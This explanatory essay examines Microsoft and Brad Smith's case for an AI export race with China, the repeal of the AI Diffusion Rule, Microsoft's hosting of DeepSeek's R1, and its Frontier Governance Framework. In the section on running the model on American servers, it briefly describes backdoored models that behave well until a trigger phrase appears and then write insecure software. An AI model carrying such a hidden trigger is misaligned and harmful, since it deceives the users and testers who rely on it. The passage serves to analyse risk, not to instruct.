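# Microsoft and Brad Smith on the AI race with China and AI safety

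## What Brad Smith means by an AI race with China

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, represents the company in its dealings with governments. His central claim in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) was that the United States and China are racing to spread their AI to other countries, and that much of the contest would play out within four years. Microsoft published the piece on 3 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began, and in it Smith set out what he hoped the new administration would do about AI. Microsoft was then one of the world's largest cloud providers, renting out computing power from its own data centres, and a close partner of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It was on course to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, more than half of that in the United States.

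### The argument of January 2025

Smith begins with "general-purpose technology", a term from economic history for a technology that raises productivity in nearly every sector. His examples are ironworking in eighteenth-century Britain, electricity and machine tools in the United States from the late 1800s, and computer chips and software in the later twentieth century. Each drove an industrial revolution, and he expects AI to drive the next.

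If that is right, a country gains by using AI widely, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. The January post only partly makes this point, in a passage on how training spread earlier technologies. British apprenticeships spread ironworking, American land-grant colleges trained the mechanical engineers who spread machine tools, and university computer science departments trained the people who spread software. Smith stated the point fully only in May, when he told the Senate that the countries that benefit most from a technology are often not the ones where it was invented.

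Smith wrote that the race for international influence "likely will be won by the fastest first mover" because of network effects, which make some products more valuable as more people use them. He argued that a country that standardises on a Chinese platform will probably stay on it. He did not explain how network effects apply to AI, but presumably developers write applications for the platform most customers have, workers learn their skills on it, and leaving becomes harder every year.

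Smith cites telecommunications as evidence that the United States could lose. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early equipment and defined the international standards. Then the Chinese manufacturer Huawei invested in its products, the Chinese government subsidised their sale, especially in developing countries, and Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many national networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security consequences for 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks. In January 2025 Smith saw early signs of the same pattern in AI. China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and was promising to build data centres for them.

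American and European telecoms firms could not compete with those subsidies, but Smith argued that AI companies can, because private investors will fund them. Microsoft had announced more than $35 billion of investment in 14 countries over three years. It was working with G42, the sovereign AI company of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to bring AI infrastructure to Kenya, and with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX on a fund that might total $100 billion. Smith thought China would find this private investment difficult to match, so Washington did not need to counter Chinese subsidies with public money. He wanted it instead to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" at home and write export controls (government limits on selling sensitive goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips) that let American firms supply friendly countries quickly. He also said that American AI is more trustworthy than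 most Chinese products, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

### Which race

In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, Smith said a country "can win a lap but lose the race" and divided the contest into three parts. The first is innovation, for which he said the United States needs data centres, a bigger electricity grid, faster permits, publicly funded research, open government data for training models, and half a million new electricians over a decade. The second is diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use within the United States. To support it, he asked for AI teaching in schools and community colleges and for government agencies to use AI themselves. The third is exports, on which he repeated his January argument almost word for word.

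Unlike Smith, many people use "AI race" to mean a contest to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all mental work, or a superintelligence that far exceeds them. The Wire China reported that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman presented losing that contest as an existential threat to America's future, and that the Biden administration's chip controls were partly an attempt to secure the lead. Such a race has a finish line and perhaps one permanent winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts it with a platform race, in which several winners can coexist and success depends on breadth of adoption.

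Smith's race is much closer to the platform race, and he expects it to be long. In CSIS's podcast *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (July 2025), he asked how long past technologies took to reach everyday use by 80 percent of Americans. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Smith sits on its board. Electricity and the telephone took half a century, he said, because someone had to build a grid, while radio and the internet took 15 to 20 years. He put AI in the faster group but doubted that any technology could reach that level in under a decade.

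This timetable is somewhat at odds with the talk of a fastest first mover. If adoption takes twenty years, it is unclear why the first few years should decide the outcome. The two claims are consistent only if countries choose a platform early and then cannot easily leave it. Smith's case for urgency therefore depends far more on lock-in than on the power of any particular model.

### The campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule

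The choice between these races bore directly on policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described three approaches Washington might take to exporting American AI, two of which, control and diffusion, were opposites. Supporters of control, including many national security officials who expected dramatic advances soon, thought it too risky to let the technology spread beyond a few close allies, while those who favoured diffusion thought the risk was worth taking.

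In its last days, the Biden administration largely favoured control. Its AI Diffusion Rule, announced on 13 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. According to GZERO Media's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far*, close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits on buying American AI chips, a middle group faced significant limits, and rivals such as China and Russia could buy none. The rule would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

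In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February 2025, Smith objected to the rule's numerical caps on the middle tier of countries, which included Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He supported the requirement that advanced chips go only to certified, secure data centres, and the strict duties on operators to stop chips from reaching China and adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to enforce these provisions.

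Smith said the rule would start doing damage before any country reached its cap. Customers planning for growth want to know that they can buy more computing capacity later. If they doubt this, they start looking for another supplier now, and Smith thought that supplier would obviously be Chinese. In his view, the rule would be a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

That last step is weaker than he made it sound. In January he said that chips were scarce and that American technology was better at every level, from chips to applications. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies national security, judged in July that American controls were increasingly hindering China's AI capabilities. It is unclear what a Swiss bank or an Israeli ministry could have bought from China in 2025 in the quantities that the caps ruled out. The worry is more plausible for later years, once China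 makes more chips.

Smith's security standards also don't fully answer the control camp. Guarded data centres make it harder to smuggle chips or misuse a service. But someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years may also worry about how much computing capacity sits outside the closest allies, however well guarded it is, and only a limit on quantity addresses that worry. Smith's reply is implicit in the kind of race he describes, in which losing customers does more harm over twenty years than allowing that capacity abroad.

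He repeated the request in his Senate testimony on 8 May. On the same day, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, posted that the rule "must go". Five days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement echoed Smith's complaint that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. But the White House already opposed the rule, so there is no way to tell how much his campaign contributed.

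The order not to enforce the rule covered all of it, including the data centre standards that Smith wanted to keep. In place of those standards, the department issued guidance on topics including protecting supply chains against diversion and the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. It promised a replacement rule but, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out, gave no date or indication of its contents.

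In July Smith told CSIS that he would instead like to use 123 Agreements as a template for AI. The United States has exported nuclear power technology under these treaties since the 1950s, and buyers accept safeguards against diversion and weapons use. Smith said the treaties had inspired much of the arrangement between Microsoft, G42 and the two governments. All of this concerned sales to friendly countries. The debate had moved well beyond Smith's posts by 9 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China itself for a 25 percent fee. Babic and Wong (2026) discuss that decision in an essay that calls the "AI race" a misnomer.

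### What Jeffrey Ding's theory supports

Smith's account of industrial history closely follows the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In "AI and the Rise of Great Powers", an episode of his podcast *Tools and Weapons*, Smith called Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* the most important technology book of 2024. He said Microsoft had bought 600 copies and that he had given the first to its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

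Ding compared the leading powers in three industrial revolutions and asked why one pulled ahead in each. He found that the winner had institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to put a new technology to work, though it did not necessarily train the best scientists. Britain in the late nineteenth century trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained enough, but its courses gave little time to practical work in the laboratory and the workshop. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics but concentrated its computer science in a few centres, while American universities experimented with many kinds of programme and spread software skills more widely.

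This is good support for the diffusion race at home, but Ding's theory gives less support to the export race. In the same conversation, he argued that China's wish for home-grown technologies would slow its adoption of AI, because a country that wants to adopt quickly should be open to many suppliers. "You shouldn't be that concerned about who is supplying the technology," he said, "at least according to my theory." Smith had just made a similar point, that a country does not need its own chips if it has a secure source of supply.

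If businesses in Kenya or Poland become more productive with AI, their own country gets the growth, whether the data centre is American or Chinese. If the data centre is American, the United States gets the revenue and perhaps some influence. Smith gave CSIS reasons to value the revenue, such as jobs in AI services and the large backup generators that Microsoft ships to Warsaw from factories in Indiana and Minnesota. These are the ordinary benefits of exporting, and under Ding's theory of how great powers rise, they are not decisive.

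Ding is also less alarmed about China than Smith. He argued in Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that China is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it, and pointed to how slowly its businesses have taken up industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he urged Washington to prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Smith could fully endorse that advice, but it has little bearing on who should build data centres in Africa.

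Ding's theory is also open to doubt because it draws on technologies that took decades to spread. He concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. That would give the people who worry about a sprint a better case against both Smith and Ding.

### How far the Huawei comparison carries

Smith uses the Huawei story to argue that moving first wins and that a customer, once won, stays. The story supports the first claim poorly. In his own telling, Western companies moved first and set the standards, then lost to a later, subsidised competitor. At CSIS he said that Chinese firms practically drove the Western suppliers of 4G and 5G equipment out of Africa. The claim can still hold if "first" means first into each country with each new generation of equipment, but even then price seems to have mattered at least as much as speed.

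The comparison is better when it comes to how long technology stays in place, at least for hardware. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* proposed that Washington help developing countries obtain American AI and ask them in return, among other things, to remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. The first Trump administration had taken up the problem five years earlier, and the equipment was still in place.

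AI models are much easier to replace. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding gave the example of Perplexity, an American AI company whose subscribers can use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Perplexity had earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, retrained to remove its censorship. Ding was criticising a paper by the AI developer Anthropic, and he called the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI system "fanciful at best". The same objection applies to Smith's picture of a country standardising on "China's AI platform". First movers also did not appear to have shut out competitors by early 2026. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) reported that American companies dominated the frontier while cheaper Chinese models were popular around the world.

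Smith's testimony divides AI into three layers, and his analogy with telecoms equipment fits some better than others. The bottom layer, data centres and chips, fits fairly closely because it is expensive and stays in place once installed. The
middle layer is the models, which a developer can often swap with modest work. The top layer is applications, which can lock customers in through habits and stored data, as office software has long done. Lock-in is therefore possible, mostly in the bottom and top layers, but a country could well run Chinese models in an American data centre, and it would then be unclear who had won the race.

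### What Microsoft's own figures show

Since 2025, Microsoft has published estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the UAE led the first estimates with 59.4 percent, followed by Singapore with 58.6, while the United States stood at 26.3 percent and China at 15.4. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that by the first quarter of 2026 the UAE had reached 70.1 percent, and the United States had risen from 24th place to 21st with 31.3 percent. The world average was 17.8 percent, with 27.5 in the Global North and 15.4 in the Global South, and the gap was widening.

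The United States has the leading models but ranks well down the table for adoption, which supports the idea that invention and adoption are different things. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* concluded that countries can reach high adoption without building frontier models or even data centres, and credited access to technology, education and coordinated policy. By Microsoft's count, the United States was still some way ahead of China in adoption, which matters most according to Ding's theory. That gap is more striking because the same report put China less than six months behind the United States in model performance.

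These are rough estimates based on usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft, which the company adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. The estimates depend most on this adjustment where people reach AI through phones and local services, as in China. They also count people who used a product only once in a quarter, while Smith was talking about everyday use at CSIS. Still, 70 percent of working-age people in the UAE were using AI within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, which suggests that his timeline of 15 to 20 years may be too long for some countries.

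The figures are almost no help in judging the export race, because they measure how many people use AI but not whose AI they use. A Kenyan student who uses a Chinese model raises Kenya's score as much as one who uses ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's interest in the conclusion

Smith was open about Microsoft's commercial interest. In the February post he wrote that the company's ability to keep growing and investing "depends in important part on exporting our technology services". The caps would have restricted its expansion in countries where it already had significant data centres, including Poland, where he had just announced a $700 million expansion.

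Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason to check Smith's premises carefully, but it does not make them false. Whether a Polish company that cannot count on American chips will turn to a Chinese supplier does not depend on who raises the question. Carnegie Endowment researchers, who do not sell cloud services, also wanted Washington to promote American AI in the developing world.

The interest matters most for the premise about private capital. Smith is right about the amounts. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) compared the $53 billion that the Chinese technology company Alibaba planned to invest over three years with roughly $650 billion from four American companies in a single year. But companies invest where they expect a return. In *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, the Foundation for American Innovation accepts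 that the United States should race to become the world's default supplier of AI, but doubts that the market will achieve this unaided, since firms may prefer lucrative partners to strategic ones. The nine countries Smith named in February include several rich ones and none in sub-Saharan Africa, the setting of his cautionary tale about Huawei. By July 2025 he had moved some way towards the foundation's view. In January he had allowed that development banks and foreign aid "may have a role to play" in some places. At CSIS he said that development finance from the US government and the World Bank would probably be needed so that "American AI reaches Africa before Chinese AI rules the continent".

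## DeepSeek and the claim that American AI is more trusted

Near the end of his January 2025 post, Smith wrote that "American products are more trusted than their Chinese counterparts". A little earlier, he had made a different claim, that many American companies were building AI "more trustworthy than most products from China". Surveys or sales could help show whether people trust American products more, but finding out whether the products deserve that trust requires testing them.

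To support the claim that American AI is more trusted, Smith listed what Microsoft designs its AI to protect, namely cybersecurity, privacy, digital safety and "other responsible uses". He also pointed to data centres that meet the US government's highest security standards, and to cooperation on regulation among the democracies of North America, Europe, Asia and the Pacific. He did not cite any surveys or tests.

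Trust in an AI product can mean at least three things. One is privacy, or where users' data goes and who can read it. Another is whether the answers are censored or slanted. A third is safety, which includes whether the model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it would act against the wishes of the people running it. A product can do well on one and badly on another. A model running on a laptop with no internet connection doesn't send users' data anywhere, but it may still refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or it may give instructions for making nerve gas.

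Most of Smith's list, including privacy, cybersecurity and guarded data centres, concerns data. "Digital safety" and "responsible uses" touch loosely on misuse, but he mentioned neither slanted answers nor loss of control. In the Senate that May, he also used "trust" to refer to reliable supply, which doesn't depend on what the supplier's AI is like. He said the United States had to "win the trust of the rest of the world", and later complained that, through its caps on chip exports, it had told 120 nations they could not count on American supply.

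### Microsoft offers R1 on its own cloud

Within weeks of Smith's post, Microsoft had to decide what to do about a Chinese model that its customers wanted. DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it is open-weight, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek said that R1 matched or beat leading American products on a range of benchmarks and had cost far less to build. On Monday 27 January, technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion. Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, reported that day that Microsoft's chief executive was optimistic even as the company's shares fell.

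Two days later Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue of more than 1,800 models that developers can run on its cloud, and to GitHub, its site for software developers. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* said the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including security reviews and automated assessments of its behaviour. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find out how it fails. A content filter was on by default, but customers could opt out of it.

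Microsoft published no test results with the announcement, so customers could not learn from it how often R1 complied with dangerous requests or how the model compared with the American models in the same catalogue. The testing must also have been quick, since DeepSeek had released R1 that same month. The announcement did not cover censorship or political slant. It supports the claim that Microsoft checked R1 for safety before selling access to it, but does not show how safe R1 was.

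Microsoft had more say over the models it got from OpenAI than over DeepSeek's R1. Smith told the Senate in May that OpenAI first ran its own process, and that a joint Deployment Safety Board then decided whether a model was safe to deploy. DeepSeek had already released R1 publicly, so Microsoft had no say over its release, but it could still decide whether to host R1, whether to change its own copy and what safeguards to add.

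On Microsoft's quarterly earnings call the same day, Nadella said that DeepSeek "has some real innovations", some of which OpenAI had also found in its o1 model, and that these would now become commodities (Microsoft, 2025). He said that when the price of running a model falls, people use more AI and developers write more applications, which was "all good news" for a company that sells both cloud computing and the software that runs PCs. He added that customers would soon be able to run smaller versions of R1 on their own Windows machines.

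Another analyst asked whether it mattered to Microsoft if customers used proprietary or open models. Nadella replied that applications already used many models at once. He said developers should start with the best one available and then substitute others to reduce cost and delay. He didn't mention which country a model came from. His answer was sensible for a cloud company, but it is hard to reconcile with Smith's description of a race between an American platform and a Chinese one.

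Microsoft had a particular reason to be wary of DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, also on 29 January, that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating a group linked to DeepSeek. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said Microsoft's security researchers had seen individuals taking large amounts of data the previous autumn through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had alerted OpenAI.

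The suspicion was that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. Microsoft declined to comment.

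The suspicion was about how DeepSeek made R1, and even if it was right, customers' data would be no less safe. But it bears on whether DeepSeek is a trustworthy company, and Microsoft evidently did not think that question had to be settled before it started selling R1.

### Smith's answer in the Senate

Microsoft came to base its position on the difference between DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model. In a security post of 13 February, Microsoft (2025) warned businesses that the data collection and security practices of the consumer app, which DeepSeek hosted on its own servers, might not meet their requirements, "as is often the case with consumer-focused apps". Microsoft offered tools for finding out which outside AI apps employees were using. In the same post, it showed customers how to secure the R1 model on Azure.

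Smith was blunter before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. Senator Jacky Rosen had introduced one bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices and another to extend the ban to federal contractors. She asked him how the United States should treat AI from adversarial countries, and whether they might use it to promote an ideology or collect sensitive American data. In the transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its open model. He said Microsoft barred its employees from using the app and kept it out of its app store because of "data going back to China" and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda.

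This was the first time Microsoft had publicly acknowledged the ban on staff use, according to People Matters' *Microsoft employees are banned from using DeepSeek*. The statement also clearly addressed slant, which Smith had left out in January.

He said the model was different because Microsoft could "go in it, analyze it, and change the code" to remove "the harmful side effects". He did not tell Rosen what those side effects were, how Microsoft had removed them, or how it knew they were gone. His general advice was to put security first and then go forward.

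### What running the model on American servers settles

The DeepSeek app sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek's servers, where the model runs. That text might include a contract, a medical history or unreleased software. DeepSeek's practices and the Chinese authorities determine what happens to it next. An American company can ask its employees to be careful, but it has no control over the servers.

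Open weights are a very large file of numbers, which Microsoft copies to its own data centre and runs with its own software. A customer's question goes to Microsoft, and the answer comes from Microsoft. The file cannot send anything to China by itself, and DeepSeek need not know that the customer exists. If the customer runs a small version on a PC, the question need not leave the machine. The customer still has to trust Microsoft's security, but the objection about data going to China no longer applies, so Smith was right to treat the app and the model differently on this point.

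Slant is a different problem because it comes from training. If DeepSeek trained a model to avoid certain subjects or to give the Chinese government's account of them, that behavior is in the model's weights, and Microsoft copies it with the model. A filter for harmful content may block instructions for making a bomb, but it usually won't block a polite, one-sided paragraph about Taiwan, because the paragraph contains nothing the filter is designed to catch.

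Smith's phrase about changing "the code" is misleading, because a model's weights contain no line about Taiwan that a programmer could find and rewrite, as they could in ordinary software. Developers usually change a model's answers by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. This can work to some degree, and Perplexity tried it with R1. But the only way to learn how well it worked is to ask the retrained model many questions, including ones that Perplexity did not think of.

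Hidden flaws are an even harder problem. A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, could in principle make a model behave well until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and then write insecure software or leave out a warning. Testers who don't know the phrase may never see the behaviour, and moving the model to servers in Virginia or Dublin would not remove the flaw. At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the possibility of "back doors" in models trained on technology that Americans do not trust. He gave no example, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so his remark is not evidence that R1 has such a flaw.

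Hosting a model also doesn't make it safe against misuse. Microsoft can filter requests, watch for attacks and close customers' accounts on its own service, but those protections don't apply when somebody downloads the same weights and runs them elsewhere.

The hosting argument also weakens Smith's case for American AI abroad. If running open weights on a trusted server solves the data problem for Microsoft, it also solves it for a bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Jakarta with its own servers. A government worried about both American and Chinese access to its data could reasonably prefer a Chinese model it runs itself to an American model available only through an American company. Openness may therefore matter more than nationality for protecting data. Smith's claim would then have to rest on slant and safety, and he said far less about those.

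### Whether trust wins customers

Smith told the committee that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race. If people trust American AI more, and if they choose what to buy based on trust, American companies should have an advantage that cheap Chinese models cannot easily remove.

Not all the senators and witnesses seemed sure that American AI was more trusted. Senator Ted Budd worried that developers, particularly in developing economies, would want to build on accessible Chinese models. Altman replied that OpenAI would release its own open model that summer because it wanted people to build on American technology. He didn't say that distrust would keep developers away from DeepSeek. His answer suggests that American companies had to offer models that developers could download and adapt, since that was what made the Chinese models attractive.

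By March 2026 Microsoft was offering developers more such models. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros 'Cowork' Feature for Copilot, AI Updates* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added the services of Fireworks AI, a company that specialises in running open models quickly, to its Foundry catalogue. The preview began with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three Chinese models: DeepSeek-v3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Microsoft recommended the service to customers who needed the latest open models "from emerging frontier labs". The catalogue doesn't measure demand, but Microsoft clearly expected some business customers to want Chinese models.

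Microsoft then considered using a DeepSeek model in Copilot Cowork, its AI agent that carries out long office tasks using a worker's emails, files and meetings. An agent may call a model many times in a single task, which makes it expensive to run. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported on 16 June that Microsoft had moved the product to usage-based pricing and was exploring a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, said that some users ran hundreds of tasks a week and that "the costs can go very high".

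Microsoft's assurances to Axios followed the distinction Smith had drawn in the Senate. The model would run entirely on Azure, so customers' data would stay in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes "aimed at reducing bias", and customers would not have to use it. The assurance about data is strong, for the reasons given above. The assurance about bias only states an aim, so a buyer would need test results to know whether Microsoft had achieved it.

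Hidden flaws matter more in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can act. Cowork can draft replies, prepare documents and use websites through a browser. *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running log of Cowork releases, reports that automations triggered by events such as an incoming email can see only what the user can see, and by default they prepare drafts for the user to approve (ilyagrebnov, 2026). Such limits reduce the harm a faulty model can do, whether the model is Chinese or American. They are probably a better reason to trust Cowork than its model's country of origin.

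Microsoft had not confirmed its choice of model when Axios reported. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), published the same day, announced "Cowork 1", a fine-tuned model due in the coming weeks. It also said that in Microsoft's tests Copilot Cowork had cost 30 to 40 percent less per prompt than Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to the same Microsoft 365 data. On 24 August the release log still listed Cowork 1 as "coming soon" and did not name the underlying model, so it is not established that Microsoft chose DeepSeek.

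Microsoft considered using a Chinese model, which counts against the simple version of Smith's claim that American AI is more trusted. Microsoft has long had access to OpenAI's models, its customers include some of the world's richest companies, and Smith had told the Senate about Chinese propaganda a year earlier. If cost could still make a Chinese model worth considering at Microsoft, distrust is unlikely to keep a small business in Ghana from using one.

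A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. Customers who would not use DeepSeek's own app may trust an American host enough to use a Chinese model through it. That would be good for Microsoft, which earns money from hosting regardless of who trained the model, but less good for the companies that train American models. Altman wanted the world to adopt "the entire U.S. stack", from chips to applications. He told the senators that separating the layers would not work well in practice, but Microsoft already separates them by offering Chinese models in its catalogue.

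It also makes a "trusted American product" harder to define. Microsoft plans to let Cowork's automatic mode choose Cowork 1 for everyday tasks. If Cowork 1's underlying model turns out to be DeepSeek's, an employee who leaves the setting unchanged could have their email summarised by a Chinese model that has an American name and runs on an American server.

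## Microsoft's voluntary commitments and its Frontier Governance Framework

Whether American AI deserves more trust depends partly on how carefully its makers test it. Microsoft has addressed this for its own models mainly through a series of voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required it to make.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 Microsoft and six other AI companies promised at the White House to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Microsoft also promised to apply the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, across its AI work, to support a pilot of a national computing resource for researchers, and to argue for a national registry of high-risk AI systems. None of these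 promises set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and fifteen other companies made around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft published its own policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025, a month after Smith's post on the race with China.

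### How the framework works

The framework covers what Microsoft calls tracked high-risk capabilities, AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety at scale. The first version listed three: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research.

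Microsoft starts with a screening test that takes little work, the leading indicator assessment, which benchmarks general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering. Microsoft treats these as precursors to dangerous abilities, presumably because a model that reasons badly about chemistry is unlikely to be much help with a chemical weapon. It runs the tests during training, before release, and at least every six months after that.

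If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it in more depth for dangerous abilities. Testers attack the model and try to bring out its best performance, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or having several copies work together. They are supposed to put in as much effort as a real attacker could, because a model that looks harmless in a plain chat window may do much more with good software around it.

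Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. For weapons, "medium" means the model gives an expert some help with a known threat. "High" includes giving meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education, and "critical" includes making it much easier for a low-skilled person to build a known weapon. Microsoft chose descriptions over numbers because the science of testing is still new. With descriptions, two careful assessors could disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

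Microsoft can release a model with a low or medium risk rating under its ordinary rules. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. Executive officers, or their delegates, then decide whether to release the model. They receive a written case that the safeguards are adequate, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until it can.

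That promise is firmly worded, but Microsoft decides when the condition is met. The framework provides for internal audit and board oversight but gives no outsider a veto, and it does not name the executive officers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Smith leads the company's Responsible AI Council with its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Smith therefore helps oversee the programme that could hold a model back, while also arguing that America must move fast abroad.

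### An example: a model that works for days

Suppose Microsoft trains a model that can complete several days' worth of varied office work unaided and recover from complicated errors along the way. That meets the description of "high" for advanced autonomy. ("Critical" would require it to automate the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.)

Microsoft could not release the model yet. It would have to restrict access to the weights, encrypt them, and have security testers try to steal them. It would also have to apply safety mitigations, test the model again, and bring the rating down to medium before the executive officers could approve a release. If it could not lower the rating, it would have to pause.

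Lowering the rating would be awkward for Microsoft because customers would be paying for the model's ability to work for days. A "medium" model can do only a few hours' work and needs a person to sort out complex errors. By contrast, Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas and lose few customers. Microsoft could make the model ask for approval before important steps, as Copilot Cowork does, but this would not make the model any less capable.

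The framework is ambiguous on this point. It requires the model's "capabilities" to rate low or medium after mitigation, which suggests that Microsoft would have to weaken the model or hold it back. But it also lets assessors consider safeguards in the surrounding system, which suggests that approval steps might be enough. The second reading is much more convenient for Microsoft because it sells agents.

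### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft revised the framework after a year. In the change log of the new *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company linked the revision to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York. These rules give such documents some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that companies that sign the EU code must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

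| | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Tighter, but incomplete |
| Trigger for screening | Over 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, or expected frontier capabilities | Scope of EU, California and New York law | Mixed |
| Screening after post-training | Not a separate stage | Required | Tighter |
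| Repeat of deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile | Looser |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Publication of revisions | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Tighter |
| Outside testers | "As appropriate" | Staff independent of the developers decide; Microsoft discloses their role "where applicable" | Slightly tighter |

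The new trigger is the hardest change to judge. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10^26 of them is an enormous training run. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much, so the new trigger is stricter for very large models. But the old version also covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, however little computing power its training used. Dropping that trigger could matter for small, efficient models.

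Microsoft's own reasoning model shows how this might work. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model, gives about 35 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion training tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts the training at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning. That is just under the EU line, and reinforcement learning may have pushed the total over it. A better model of the same size could also fall below the line. Under the 2025 rules, Microsoft would still have had to screen that model if the company expected frontier performance from it.

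Because the framework's trigger is tied to the law, legislators can also change the framework's scope. If they raised their thresholds or repealed the laws, Microsoft would have to screen fewer models, even if the framework's text stayed the same.

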